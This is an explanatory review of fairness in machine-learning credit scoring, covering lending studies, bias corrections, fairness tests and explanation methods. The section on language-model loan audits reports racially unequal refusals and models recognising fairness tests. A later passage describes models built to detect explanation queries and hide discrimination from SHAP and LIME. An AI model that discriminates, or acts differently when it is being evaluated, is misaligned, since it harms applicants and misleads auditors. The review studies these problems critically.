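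The study isn't fully independent either. The platform is anonymous, but conference slides by Di Maggio and colleagues list Carmichael at Upstart Network, part of the lender whose monitor found lower approval rates for Black applicants. Both findings could be true of the same lender, because a model can approve many people whom a traditional score would miss and still approve a smaller share of one group than of another. A variable such as education may also help some thin-file applicants and hurt others.

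In *FinTech Lending to Borrowers with No Credit History*, Chioda, Gertler and colleagues note that online lenders mostly serve people who already have a formal credit history and use conventional bureau scores as inputs, despite the industry's promise to reach people without one. Using data from a large Mexican online lender, they found that purchases through a delivery app effectively predicted repayment by borrowers with no credit history. Predicting repayment for these borrowers is harder than improving predictions for people with a short credit history. The method still leaves out people who don't use the app, who may be poorer or live outside the cities it serves.

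Chioda and colleagues also found that training separate models for men and women could make lending fairer with little effect on accuracy. Blattner and Nelson tried separate models to close a gap in accuracy between races and income groups, but the models made little difference. The two results are compatible because a separate model can change how many women the lender approves without ranking them more accurately.

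### Higher rates for the same risk

More precise scores wouldn't remove price differences unrelated to risk. In *Consumer-lending discrimination in the FinTech Era*, Bartlett, Morse and colleagues (2022) looked for such differences using the way American mortgages are guaranteed. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two government-sponsored companies, buy many of the loans and guarantee them against default. They charge for the guarantee according to a grid based mainly on the borrower's credit score and the size of the loan relative to the house's value. Two borrowers in the same cell should therefore cost the lender the same in credit risk. If one of them pays a higher rate, the lender can't easily justify this by saying that she was more likely to default.

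Bartlett and colleagues found that Latino and Black borrowers paid significantly higher rates than other borrowers of equivalent risk, particularly in neighbourhoods with a large minority population. The same was true of loans insured by the Federal Housing Administration, a government agency. The researchers estimated the total cost to minority borrowers at more than $450 million a year.

Lending online didn't reliably narrow the gaps. On loans for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the gaps were similar at fintech and traditional lenders. On FHA loans, the gaps at fintech lenders were smaller in 2009–2015, but for 2018–2019 Bartlett and colleagues report a smaller gap only for refinancing. In a 2018 draft of the study, they also examined approvals and found signs of discrimination at traditional lenders but not at fintech lenders. The main findings of the published version are about prices.

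The design accounts well for default risk but less well for other reasons why rates differ. American borrowers can pay "discount points", an upfront fee that buys a lower interest rate. Suppose two people take the same loan, and one pays $2,000 at the start to cut her rate by a quarter of a percentage point. If the records contain only the rates, the other borrower appears to be overcharged. Bhutta and Hizmo studied FHA loans and argue that differences in how often groups pay for points may explain much of the apparent gap. That would make the $450 million a poor measure of unequal treatment, though it would still be unclear whether lenders offer points to everyone on the same terms.

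A study from Case Western Reserve University and the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, was more favourable to fintech lenders. It found little or no gap in the terms they gave Black and Hispanic borrowers, according to National Mortgage Professional's *Fintech Mortgage Proven To Reduce Racial Bias In Lending* (2021). The title's "Proven" is too strong for one study that conflicts with another. The results may differ partly because this study also adjusted for loan size. Making a small mortgage costs a lender nearly as much as making a large one, so small loans tend to carry higher rates. If minority borrowers take smaller loans, adjusting for size will shrink the gap. Whether this adjustment is right depends on whether the higher rates on small loans reflect higher costs.

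### Why the studies can disagree

Some of the disagreements between studies arise because they measured different things. Fuster and colleagues found that a better model could widen gaps in interest rates, whereas *Invisible Primes* found that an online platform's model widened access to loans. Fuster and colleagues gave both of their models the same data on mortgage borrowers, while the online platform had new data on people whom traditional scores reject. Mortgages are also secured by a house, so the cost of an error isn't the same as on a personal loan.

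Bartlett and colleagues' study of fintech mortgages is better evidence about online pricing than about whether machine learning estimates default fairly. Fintech lenders in this research are mainly those that take applications online, so the results are not direct evidence about learned credit models. When these lenders sell a loan to Fannie Mae or Freddie Mac, they set the price but must meet the buyer's rules on credit risk, which the buyer applies with its own software.

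Missing data on race can change the measured gap in approval rates between groups, or even create one. If a lender approves 60% of one group and 50% of another equally large group, and a researcher who infers race from names and addresses puts a random 20% of each group in the wrong one, the measured rates will be 58% and 52%, a gap of six points instead of ten. Real mistakes aren't random, because a method that uses addresses is better at recognising minority applicants who live in minority neighbourhoods, and these applicants may have different incomes and lenders from those who live elsewhere. Blattner and Nelson checked their inferred groups against millions of mortgages on which borrowers had stated their own race, and found a strong correlation between inferred and stated race, but they could do this only for approved loans.

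Studies that look only at accepted borrowers can also reach the wrong conclusion about a lender's standards if they compare average default rates, which include many safe borrowers whom any bank would accept. In Blattner and Nelson's data, the default rate among borrowers at the edge of approval was 6.9% for minority borrowers and 6.3% for others, so the banks seem to have applied about the same standard to both groups. The average rates among all approved borrowers, 5.5% and 4.2%, might instead suggest that banks were more lenient towards minorities. The margins of error at the edge of approval are wide, though, and the true difference there could be several points in either direction.

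A simulation can change the model and hold everything else constant, but real lenders and customers react. After a bank adopts a better model, it may attract applicants whom its rivals now refuse, or keep some of the gain as profit instead of lowering rates. Records from deployed systems include these reactions but mix the model's effect with changes in marketing, customers and the economy. A bank could separate the model's effect from these other changes by introducing the new model first in a few randomly chosen regions and keeping the old one elsewhere.

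## Experiments that measure and reduce gaps between groups

Records of past lending can reveal a gap between groups, but they rarely show how a lender could have narrowed it. In an experiment, a researcher can train two models on the same loans, correct one to narrow the gap and compare the results. These experiments measure disparities, which aren't necessarily discrimination. ACPR (2026), a discussion paper from France's banking and insurance supervisor, makes this distinction and says that calling something discrimination requires a judgement about norms and context.

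A bank can correct a model at three points: in the training data, during training, or when it turns scores into decisions.

### Reweighting the training data

Reweighing gives each past borrower a weight so that, after weighting, default is equally common in every group. The weight is

weight = (share of borrowers in the group × share with the outcome) / (share with both)

In the earlier example, groups A and B each had 1,000 members, of whom 100 in A and 200 in B would default. The overall default rate is 15%, so each group would have 150 defaulters if default were unrelated to group. Each of A's defaulters therefore gets a weight of 150/100 = 1.5, and each of B's gets 150/200 = 0.75. Good payers get 0.94 in A and 1.06 in B.

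A model trained on the weighted data gains less accuracy from variables that stand in for group membership. The bank needs to know the group of each past borrower, but not of new applicants. However, B's default rate is 15% in the weighted data instead of 20%, so the model's PDs will tend to be too low for B and too high for A. If the bank then recalibrates each group separately, much of the gap returns.

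### Penalising unfairness during training

Ordinary training minimises prediction error alone. A method called the prejudice remover adds a penalty, so that training minimises

prediction error + η × Σ P(d, g) ln [P(d, g) / (P(d)P(g))]

Here d is the predicted outcome, g is the group, and the sum covers every combination of the two. The penalty is zero when the model approves the same share of each group. If the groups are equally large, the penalty is 0.086 when the model approves 80% of group A and 40% of group B, and 0.005 when it approves 60% and 50%. Each training step can make predictions slightly worse if that narrows the gap enough, and η sets how much accuracy can be lost in exchange.

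Adversarial debiasing trains a second neural network to predict each borrower's group from the first network's score and the true outcome. The first network is trained to predict default while making the second less accurate. Because the second network also receives the true outcome, the first has to remove only the information about group that its score adds to that outcome. This pushes it towards equal error rates across groups instead of equal approval rates.

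### Changing decisions near the cut-off

Reject option classification leaves the model unchanged and alters only its least certain decisions. The bank chooses a band of scores around its cut-off. Inside the band, it approves everyone from the disadvantaged group and refuses everyone else. It adjusts the band's width until the gap between groups on past loans is small enough.

Suppose the cut-off is a PD of 9.1% and the band runs from 7% to 12%. The bank now approves members of B with a PD of up to 12% but members of A only up to 7%, so in effect each group has its own cut-off. With the earlier margin of €600 and loss of €6,000, the bank expects to lose €192 on a borrower at 12% and gives up an expected €138 by refusing one at 7%. This correction is the easiest to install but probably the hardest to defend legally, because the bank also has to know each new applicant's group.

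### Profit on seven sets of loans

*Fairness in Credit Scoring* (Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann, 2021), the standard reference on the drawbacks of these corrections, compared eight of them on seven datasets of 1,000 to 307,511 loans. The disadvantaged group was applicants under 25. The table shows the average changes from a model trained without correction, for six of the eight methods. The error gap combines the differences between groups in the share of good payers refused and the share of defaulters approved.

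| Method | Where it enters | AUC | Profit | Error gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Training data | −3.2% | −23.0% | 61% smaller |
| Prejudice remover | Training | +0.4% | −4.3% | 9% smaller |
| Adversarial debiasing | Training | −0.2% | −13.9% | 3% smaller |
| Reject option classification | Decisions | −8.6% | −30.7% | 75% smaller |
| Equalised odds adjustment | Decisions | −16.2% | −59.7% | 11% larger |
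| Separate Platt scaling for each group | Scores | −0.5% | −27.0% | 108% larger |

Two of these methods, separate Platt scaling and the equalised odds adjustment, widened the gap. This is unsurprising for Platt scaling, which is meant to calibrate scores within each group. The result for the adjustment is more troubling, because it is meant to equalise error rates and failed to do so on new loans.

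Kozodoi and colleagues also looked for the best trade-offs between profit and fairness. Reducing the error gap to below 0.2 cost less than €0.01 of profit per euro lent, an average loss of 4.9%, whereas closing it completely cost more than 35% of profit. They conclude that a lender can reduce discrimination substantially at a fairly low cost.

I think that conclusion is too optimistic for an ordinary bank. The assumptions in the profit formula imply that a default costs 27.5% of the loan on average, while a good loan earns 26.6%. When the two are nearly equal, lending to riskier people costs the bank little. In the €8,000 example, by contrast, a default cost ten times what a good loan earned. The researchers also picked the best compromises by their results on the test data, so some of those results may be due to luck. The prejudice remover's cost was low partly because they tuned η to maximise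 profit.

Their error gap can also be zero when a model makes more errors of both kinds for one group, because it adds the differences in the two error rates with opposite signs, so they can cancel out. For example, the gap is zero if a model refuses 10 percentage points more of the good payers among young people than among older people, and also approves 10 points more of the defaulters. Blattner and Nelson found that American credit scores were similarly less accurate for some groups.

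### A newer test at one lender

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) used 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. Of the lender's borrowers, 15.2% defaulted within twelve months. The study compared a group defined by ethnicity and social position with everyone else. The approval ratio is the group's approval rate divided by everyone else's.

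| Model | AUC | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.734 | 0.67 |
| Neural network | 0.792 | 0.58 |
| With adversarial debiasing | 0.765 | 0.84 |

If the lender approved 60% of other applicants, it would approve about 40% of the disadvantaged group with logistic regression, 35% with the neural network and 50% after adversarial debiasing. The gap appeared even though none of the models used sensitive attributes directly. Reweighing raised the ratio of the disadvantaged group's approval rate to that of other applicants to 0.85 and lowered AUC by 0.011.

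Both corrections bring the ratio above 0.8, a common benchmark from American employment cases. However, Kumar, Hines and Dickerson (2022) say in *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms* that higher courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, and that raw approval rates are usually not enough. Alcarva's comparison of good payers is closer to that standard. Under logistic regression, those in the disadvantaged group were 16.5 percentage points less likely to be approved than the others. A difference in default rates alone would not easily explain that gap.

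Alcarva concludes that the trade-off between fairness and accuracy is weaker than people assume. The evidence comes from one lender, though, and a small loss of AUC can still be expensive. In the seven datasets above, reweighing lowered AUC by 3% and profit by 23%.

The probabilities in this study also look wrong. Logistic regression had a Brier score of 0.162, which is worse than the 0.129 from giving every applicant a PD of 15.2%. The model may have ranked applicants reasonably well even though its estimates of their risk were badly off, perhaps because of rebalancing. A lender that set prices from such PDs would need to correct them first, and the correction could change the approval ratio.

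### A statistical test for unequal treatment

Even a model that treats two groups alike will produce some gap in a finite sample. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, propose testing whether a gap is larger than chance would explain. To test for equal approval rates, the bank counts approvals and refusals in each group, works out the counts it would expect if decisions were unrelated to group, and adds up

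Σ (observed − expected)² / expected

Suppose a model approves 217 of 310 women (70%) and 525 of 690 men (76%), or 74.2% of all applicants. If it approved both groups at that overall rate, about 230 women would be approved. The chi-squared statistic, which compares the actual and expected numbers of approvals and rejections for each group, is 4.14. This is just above the 5% threshold of 3.84, so the model fails the test for equal approval rates. With half as many applicants and the same approval rates, the statistic would be 2.07 and the model would pass. To test for equal opportunity, the bank does the same calculation for good payers only. It can also compare men and women within classes of similar risk.

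If a model fails the test, the bank next looks for the features responsible. It gives every applicant the same value for one feature, such as loan purpose, then reruns the model without retraining it and repeats the test. If the model now passes, that feature is a candidate cause, because several features together may reveal an applicant's sex, and holding one of them constant can make the combination less revealing.

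Hurlin and colleagues tested credit-scoring models for gender fairness on 1,000 German loans. Most models passed once gender was removed from the inputs, but a neural network still failed. A decision tree passed at first, then failed after a small change in the range of settings they searched. Six features were candidate causes of the tree's failure, including savings, credit history and whether the applicant had a telephone. Treating every applicant as having no telephone made the tree pass and lowered AUC only from 0.839 to 0.833.

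Deleting a feature and retraining worked less well. The tree still failed without credit history, purpose or savings, presumably because it used other features in their place. Removing the status of the applicant's bank account solved the problem but lowered AUC to 0.673.

The models were trained and tested on the same German loans, so these AUCs are too high. On a larger Taiwanese credit-card dataset with 8,575 separate test cases, XGBoost and a neural network failed the test for equal approval rates. Setting the previous payment to the same amount for everyone let XGBoost pass, and its AUC fell from 0.770 to 0.767.

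A method that tries many features and values until one passes will sometimes succeed by luck, so the bank should repeat the test on loans it didn't use in the search. Models can also fail by chance. Hurlin and colleagues varied the tree's settings in 891 ways and found 33 comparable trees that failed. At a 5% threshold, about 45 out of 891 fair models would fail by chance, so those 33 are weak evidence that tuning makes models unfair. The comparison can't be exact, because the trees overlap.

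### Small groups

Passing the test can also mean that the group was too small for anyone to detect a problem. In the German data that Kozodoi and colleagues used, 19% of the 1,000 applicants were under 25, and 40% of the loans went into the test set, so it held about 76 young applicants. If they defaulted at the average rate of 30%, about 23 of them were defaulters. If a model approved 30% of those defaulters, the margin of error on that rate would be about 19 percentage points either way. With a margin that wide, nobody could tell whether a correction had halved a ten-point gap or doubled it.

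Reweighing is also unstable when a group is small. The weight for defaulters in a group equals the overall default rate divided by the group's rate. If the overall rate is 15% and a group has 20 past borrowers, two defaults give a weight of 1.5 and four defaults give 0.75. A difference of two defaults therefore determines whether the method raises or lowers the group's PDs. A small lender could combine several groups to get steadier figures, but this can hide a gap that affects only one of them.

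Outside mortgages, many American lenders don't know which group each applicant belongs to. The rules let them ask applicants about race or sex for voluntary self-testing, but Kumar and colleagues say lenders rarely do. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the US consumer-finance regulator, has sometimes estimated race from surnames and addresses. If a lender does the same, its results for a small group will include errors from misclassified applicants as well as sampling error.

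### False blocks in fraud detection

For fraud detectors, the main concern is the share of honest customers the bank blocks in each group. This is easier to measure than wrongful loan refusals, because customers can confirm that a payment was theirs and honest payments are plentiful. If a group makes 10,000 honest payments and the detector flags 1% of them, the margin of error is about 0.2 percentage points, or somewhat more if a few cardholders make many of the payments. At a fraud rate of 0.2%, the same group would have only about 20 frauds, far too few to compare recall reliably.

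Most public card data are of little use for studying gaps between groups. The 2013 dataset, for example, hides nearly all its variables. In 2022, Jesus, Pombal and co-authors, several of them at the fraud-prevention company Feedzai, released the Bank Account Fraud datasets, which include age, income and employment status. Each of the six datasets has a million artificial applications to open a bank account, modelled on real anonymised ones, and about 1% are fraudulent. Some versions contain a deliberate distortion, such as a smaller minority group or a larger difference in fraud rates between groups, so researchers can test whether a correction works on a known problem.

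The developers propose setting the model to flag 5% of honest applicants, then measuring how much fraud it catches and comparing the share of honest applicants flagged in each age group. The overall limit alone doesn't prevent a gap between age groups. If 80% of honest applicants are under 50 and the model flags 4% of them, it can flag 9% of those 50 or older and still average 5%. A false positive here stops an honest person from opening an account, which is usually worse than having to confirm a purchase.

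Some of the same researchers published FairGBM in 2023, which trains gradient boosting models with limits on differences in error rates between groups. They tested it on account-opening fraud and income data, and report little loss of accuracy. These results may not carry over to card payments, because an account application has no payment history behind it. Cards also involve a different trade-off, since a bank that raises the cut-off for older cardholders to spare them false blocks lets through more thefts from the same people.

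### Matched loan applications sent to language models

Researchers have also begun auditing large language models' loan decisions by giving them pairs of applications that differ only in a signal of race. No bank is publicly known to use a language model to decide loans, and none of the 13 banks in the ECB's workshops used generative AI for credit scoring. Tripathy and Buckmann of the Bank of England write in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) that language models are not normally used on their own to model credit risk, and that they usually predict less well from tabular data than established methods. They add that lenders might use language models to extract information from text for a conventional model, which could pass on any bias to that model.

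*Hidden in the Reasons* (Agarwal, Wilson and colleagues, 2026), the newest audit, found large gaps. The researchers took 8,373 real American mortgage applications that lenders had refused and submitted each one twice. The first version described the actual neighbourhood, where many residents belonged to a minority, and the second described a mostly white neighbourhood with a similar income level in the same metropolitan area. The applicant's finances were identical in both.

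Three of the four models refused the minority-neighbourhood version significantly more often than the white-neighbourhood version. The largest gap was 20.6 percentage points, in New York, where Llama-3.1-8B refused 54.7% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 34.0% of the white-neighbourhood ones. Mistral-7B refused both versions at nearly the same rate, but when it refused both, the reasons in its output differed. In the same New York comparison, the reason was "Other" for 51.3% of the Hispanic-neighbourhood versions and 7.7% of the white-neighbourhood ones.

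Instructions to be fair had mixed effects. The table shows the average gap in refusal rates, in percentage points.

| Added instruction | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 12.0 | 4.1 |
| Ignore neighbourhood demographics | 5.6 | 4.6 |
| Act as a fair-lending examiner | 14.1 | 3.8 |

These were small, older models, and the prompts left out the credit score, which may have made the neighbourhood seem more important. The prompts also stated the neighbourhood's minority share, which a careful lender would leave out. Agarwal and colleagues didn't use the chat format the models were trained on, which may have weakened the fairness instructions in particular.

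Larger models did much better in *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (Vohra and Ravikiran, 2026). The study tested five current systems, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, on hiring, lending and medical triage, changing only the applicant's name. None of the 36 planned comparisons between groups was significant after correction for multiple testing. For lending, the results rule out a difference in ratings as large as one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid, but they can't rule out a similar effect when the model ranks several applicants side by side. Applicants listed first gained 0.11 places on average, an effect about as large as that of race or gender.

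A name is also a weaker signal than a stated minority share, and the lending test used only 12 invented credit files. Both audits' findings could be correct for the models they tested. Vohra and Ravikiran also found that the models nearly always recognised an obvious fairness test, so good results on such a test are limited evidence of how the models behave in ordinary use.

*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in LLMs* (Bowen, Stein and colleagues, 2024), the first audit of this kind in finance, turned 1,000 real mortgage applications into 6,000 by varying the applicant's credit score and explicitly stated race. GPT-4 Turbo recommended approval 8.5 percentage points less often for Black applicants than for otherwise identical white applicants, and suggested interest rates 0.35 percentage points higher. The approval gap was wider for applicants with low credit scores. Names and cities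 associated with race also produced gaps.

Adding the words "use no bias" eliminated the approval gap and cut the interest-rate gap to 0.14 points. National Mortgage News reported this result under the headline *Telling AI not to be biased surprisingly works*, but the instructions that Agarwal and colleagues tried did not work on every model. The original gap may also vary by model. In hiring, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) found that OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white-sounding names, GPT-4o-mini favoured Black-sounding ones, and GPT-5.4-mini favoured neither. A bank would have to repeat the audit on the exact model and prompt it planned to use, and again after each update.

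A model can make equal decisions across racial groups and still contain information about race. Tripathy and Buckmann found that Google's Gemma-3 approved applicants with Black-sounding and white-sounding names at similar rates, but its internal activations differed between the two sets of names. When they amplified that difference at least fivefold and added it back into the middle of the network, many decisions flipped. Because the amplification was so strong, the experiment shows that the information can affect a decision, but not that it does so in normal use.

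Lenders are more likely to use language models to read an applicant's documents, and this step can also introduce bias. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, describes a 2026 test in which models had to flag bank deposits that "could be of foreign origin". They flagged 13.3% of the deposits linked to English names and 77% of those linked to non-English names. If a lender asked for extra paperwork for each flagged deposit, applicants with non-English names would face more delays, even if a conventional scorecard made the final decision.

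## Explanation methods and the duty to give reasons for a refusal

American lenders must give a refused applicant the main reasons for the decision, such as "balances too high compared with credit limits", or tell her that she can request them. EU law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision. A bank can read the reasons directly from a scorecard, but a more complex model requires a further calculation, which may itself be wrong. *Enhancing ML Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) gives readability as the main reason logistic regression still dominates probability-of-default modelling.

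### Dividing a score among the features

The usual calculation is SHAP, which borrows a rule that the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised for sharing the winnings of a team game. In the version that suits refusals, the bank starts with the record of a comparison customer whom it accepted. It replaces her values with the applicant's, one feature at a time, and notes how much the score changes at each step. The size of each change can depend on the order, so the bank averages over every possible order:

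φⱼ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

Here φⱼ is the contribution of feature j, n is the number of features, and the sum covers every set S of features that leaves out j. v(S) is the score of a mixed record that has the applicant's values for the features in S and the comparison customer's values for the rest. The factorials give the share of all orderings of the features in which exactly those in S come before j. The contributions add up to the difference between the applicant's score and the comparison customer's. Six features require 64 mixed records and 30 require more than a billion, so software uses shortcuts.

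Suppose a model has only two features, the share of the card limit in use (u) and the number of missed payments in the past year (m):

z = −4 + 2u + 0.5m + 0.5um

The last term makes high balances count for more when someone has also missed payments. With a cut-off of 9.1%, the bank refuses the applicant below and accepts Ana and Ben.

| | Limit in use | Missed payments | z | PD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
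| Applicant | 80% | 2 | −0.6 | 35% |
| Ana | 60% | 0 | −2.8 | 6% |
| Ben | 20% | 1 | −3.0 | 5% |

With Ana as the comparison, raising her card use to 80% adds 0.4 to z if it comes first and 0.6 if it comes after the missed payments, an average of 0.5. The missed payments add 1.6 if they come first and 1.8 if they come second, an average of 1.7. The two averages add up to 2.2, the gap in z between Ana and the applicant. Missed payments make the larger contribution, so they are the main reason for the refusal.

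When the applicant is compared with Ben, card use contributes 1.65 and missed payments only 0.75, so the main reason is now high balances. Neither answer is a mistake, even though the applicant and the model are the same in both comparisons.

Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, found such a reversal with a gradient-boosted model and simulated credit records. The applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of her available credit. The delinquency contributed most when she was compared with a broad sample of people who had only just passed, but card borrowing contributed most when she was compared with people who had passed with similar delinquencies and used 27% of their credit on average. The Shapley formula doesn't determine which comparison is right. Regulation B, which sets the US rules for refusal notices,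 permits comparisons with applicants at or slightly above the passing score or with all applicants.

Mixed records can also describe impossible people, such as someone with a €4,000 balance and a €5,000 limit who is using 20% of that limit. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this by moving the balance, the limit and the share of the limit in use together. But when the group as a whole makes a large contribution, the bank still can't tell whether to give the reason as "balance too high" or "limit too low".

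Overlapping features cause a related problem. If the model uses two columns that record the same missed payment, the explanation method may split the contribution between them. Each may then rank below a less important feature in a short list of reasons.

### Testing the stated reasons

*Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (Blattner, Stark and colleagues, 2023) tested commercial and open-source explanation tools on 3,000 credit-card applicants whom a model would refuse. The nonprofit FinRegLab ran the study with Stanford researchers and first published it in 2022. Each tool had to name four features behind each refusal. The researchers then looked for another applicant with nearly the same values for those features. If the features explain the refusal, the model should refuse that applicant too.

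Some of the tools used LIME, which makes slightly altered copies of an applicant's record, runs the model on them, and fits a small linear model to the results. The complex models in the table are XGBoost and a neural network with hundreds of features, and, in the lookalike test, two of the companies' own models.

| How the tool picked four reasons | Lookalikes accepted, complex models | Lookalikes accepted, logistic regression | Reasons two tools shared, complex models | Reasons two tools shared, logistic regression |
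|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP, largest positive contributions | 4% | 9% | 1.8 of 4 | 2.4 of 4 |
| LIME | 28% | 18% | 0.3 of 4 | 1.1 of 4 |
| At random | 33% | 27% | — | — |

On the complex models, LIME was barely better than picking features at random. SHAP did well, but only when the tool chose the features that had raised the estimated risk most. Tools that ranked features by the size of their contribution, regardless of whether it raised or lowered the estimated risk, did worse on complex models. Such a ranking can list a feature that counted in the applicant's favour as a reason for refusing her.

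For complex models, even good SHAP tools agreed on fewer than two of the four reasons for a refusal. Some of that disagreement is harmless, because one tool may pick 30-day mortgage delinquencies and another 60-day ones. Grouping features by the kind of information they contain raised agreement to 2.3 out of four.

The lookalike test can compare tools, but it can't establish that any of them found the true causes of a refusal. The credit bureau that supplied the data also hid some feature descriptions, so the researchers couldn't test how a lender would turn the features into sentences for a customer.

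A second test improved the four named features and reran the model. In the complex models, improving the features chosen by the better SHAP tools brought an average of only 13% of applicants below the cut-off, compared with 2% for randomly chosen features. When a model has hundreds of features, improving four of them rarely reverses a decision, so accurate reasons may do little to help an applicant get approved next time.

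### Advice on what to change

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have led to approval. The bank searches for an altered record x′ that is as close as possible to the applicant's record x but has a PD below the cut-off:

minimise Σ |x′ⱼ − xⱼ| / sⱼ, subject to PD(x′) < cut-off

Dividing by sⱼ, the typical spread of feature j, makes euros comparable with months. In the two-feature example, the applicant would pass with 23% of her limit in use. If her limit is €5,000, the bank could tell her that it would have approved her if she had owed €1,150 on her card instead of €4,000. She would also pass with no missed payments, but for that she can only wait until her missed payments are more than a year old.

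*NICE* (2021), which presents a search method of this kind, notes that a lender with a legal duty to explain every refusal can't use a method that fails for some applicants. Finding a realistic answer for everyone is hard. Blattner and colleagues asked companies to find each refused applicant a path to approval within a year. For logistic regression, the companies suggested an average of eight changes per applicant, which would have got 80% of applicants approved. For XGBoost, they suggested an average of 62 changes, and only 36% would have been approved. One tool reached 98%, but with 235 changes per person. About a quarter of the suggested changes were larger than any one-year change the researchers had seen in the data.

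The paths also overlapped little with the reasons for refusal, and for about a third of applicants the two had no feature in common.

Even realistic advice can mislead the applicant. She might pay off her card with a personal loan, which lowers one feature and raises another. Paying down a balance on the bank's advice may also reduce her true risk by less than the model predicts, because the model was trained on data from people who kept low balances for their own reasons.

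*The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (2019) adds that lenders routinely retrain their models, so an applicant may follow the advice and find that the criteria have changed. Some advocates argue that the lender should then honour its original promise. That would protect the applicant, but the lender might have to approve people who are bad risks according to its newer data.

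A flexible model may also favour people with two to four years in their current job over those with five or more. An applicant who is told that her employment was too short could then wait until she has five years, when the model would rate her lower. A lender can prevent this with a monotonicity constraint, which stops the model from rating an applicant lower for having more years in the job. Advice on how to get approved is also incomplete if the lender would approve her only at a much higher interest rate.

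### Reasons that change with the data

If a bank retrained its model on a slightly different sample of past loans, it might refuse the same applicant for different reasons. Chen, Calabrese and Martin-Barragan (2024), in *Interpretable machine learning for imbalanced credit scoring datasets*, tested how the rarity of defaults affects the stability of these explanations. They made defaults progressively rarer in data on British mortgages from 2016 to 2020 and found that SHAP and LIME explanations became less stable. Two public credit datasets gave similar results.

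Ballegeer, Bogaert and Benoit (2025), in *Evaluating the stability of model explanations in instance-dependent cost-sensitive credit scoring*, extended the test to models trained to reduce the lender's financial losses, so that a default on a large loan counts for more. They drew 25 training samples at each of eight default rates between 1% and 30%, keeping the sample size fixed, and explained the model's scores for the same 300 borrowers each time. One of their measures is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of a feature's importance divided by its mean. If a feature's importance is 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 in three samples, the coefficient is 0.2.

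The cost-sensitive models had significantly less stable explanations than ordinary ones, especially when defaults were rare. For boosted trees, the benefit seems too small to justify the loss of stability. Cost-sensitive training raised the share of avoidable costs saved only from 47.5% to 49.1%, while AUC fell from 0.837 to 0.803. For logistic regression, the share saved rose more, from 34.3% to 43.1%.

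These experiments change the model as well as the explanation. On the smallest dataset, a 1% default rate leaves about seven defaulters to train on, so each sample produces quite a different model. SHAP may describe each model correctly, in which case the explanations vary because the models do, and a more consistent explanation method would only hide the models' instability.

Two accurate models can also produce different reasons for refusing the same applicant. In the FinRegLab study, XGBoost had an AUC of 0.871 and the neural network 0.860. When the same SHAP tools explained both models' scores for the same applicants, only 30% of the reasons matched. An applicant refused by two lenders could therefore get two quite different lists of reasons, both accurate.

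The stability of an explanation also depends on the type of model. *Measuring the Fragility of Trust* (2026) gives LIME explanations a stability score, where higher is better. On a set of German loans, random forests scored 0.79, CatBoost 0.71, XGBoost 0.65 and LightGBM 0.64. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) repeatedly fitted one model type, XGBoost, to Taiwanese card data. The strongest and weakest features kept similar ranks, while those in the middle changed rank more. The first reason on a notice is therefore probably more reliable than the fourth. For fraud detectors, Wu's audit found that the features behind the alerts also changed from month to month.

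A lender could even exploit these methods to hide discrimination. Ballegeer and colleagues cite work by Slack and co-authors, who built models that hid discrimination against women from both SHAP and LIME. This works because both methods query the model with artificial records. A model that can detect these records can score them by a harmless rule and use the discriminatory one for real applicants.

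### Explaining a tabular foundation model

The explanation research that Baesens and colleagues review covers older kinds of credit model, and their benchmark of tabular foundation models tested only predictions. That leaves little evidence on whether SHAP would give accurate or stable reasons for a refusal based on a TabPFN-3 prediction.

In principle, SHAP works with any model that a bank can rerun on altered records. With TabPFN-3, each altered record has to go through a large network along with the bank's past loans, so the calculation takes far more computing than it does for a scorecard. However, the bank can see directly what TabPFN-3 would predict without a piece of information by deleting that column from the whole table and rerunning the model, with no retraining.

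Pointing to the past borrowers who got the largest weights in an applicant's PD doesn't fully explain a refusal. The network compares condensed records, so the weights can show that she resembles certain defaulters, but not whether her income, her debts or something else made her similar to them.

The reasons can also change when the bank replaces old loans with newer ones, even though the network stays the same. A bank that may have to justify a refusal a year later would need to keep the exact set of loans it used when it made the decision.

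### Models that people can read

Some researchers would avoid the problem by using a model that needs no separate explanation. An additive model gives each feature its own curve and adds up the results. An explainable boosting machine (EBM) also allows for some pairs of features:

z = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fⱼₖ(xⱼ, xₖ)

The program learns each curve from small trees, cycling through the features one at a time. An analyst can plot the curve for income or the grid for income and debt, see exactly what the model does, and object if the risk rises with income for no good reason. Gradient boosting can combine many features at once, which makes it more flexible but prevents this kind of plot.

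In *Improving Credit Card Fraud Detection with an Optimized Explainable Boosting Machine*, Fazel, Bakhtiary and Bigdeli (2026) found no loss of accuracy on the 2013 card data.

| Model | AUC | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| EBM | 0.983 | 92% | 76% |
| Logistic regression | 0.979 | 77% | 81% |
| XGBoost | 0.977 | 81% | 82% |

All three models used 18 features that the EBM had selected, which favours the EBM. Its lead in AUC over XGBoost was 0.004 before the selection and 0.006 after. With 492 frauds, the Hanley–McNeil formula gives each AUC a standard error of about 0.004. The EBM raised fewer false alarms and XGBoost caught more fraud, but this may only mean that their effective cut-offs differed. The result is good evidence that an EBM can compete on this dataset, but not that it is better.

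The dataset is also an odd choice for demonstrating readability. In one example, the largest contribution to a fraud alert came from V14, an anonymised component that nobody could explain to a cardholder.

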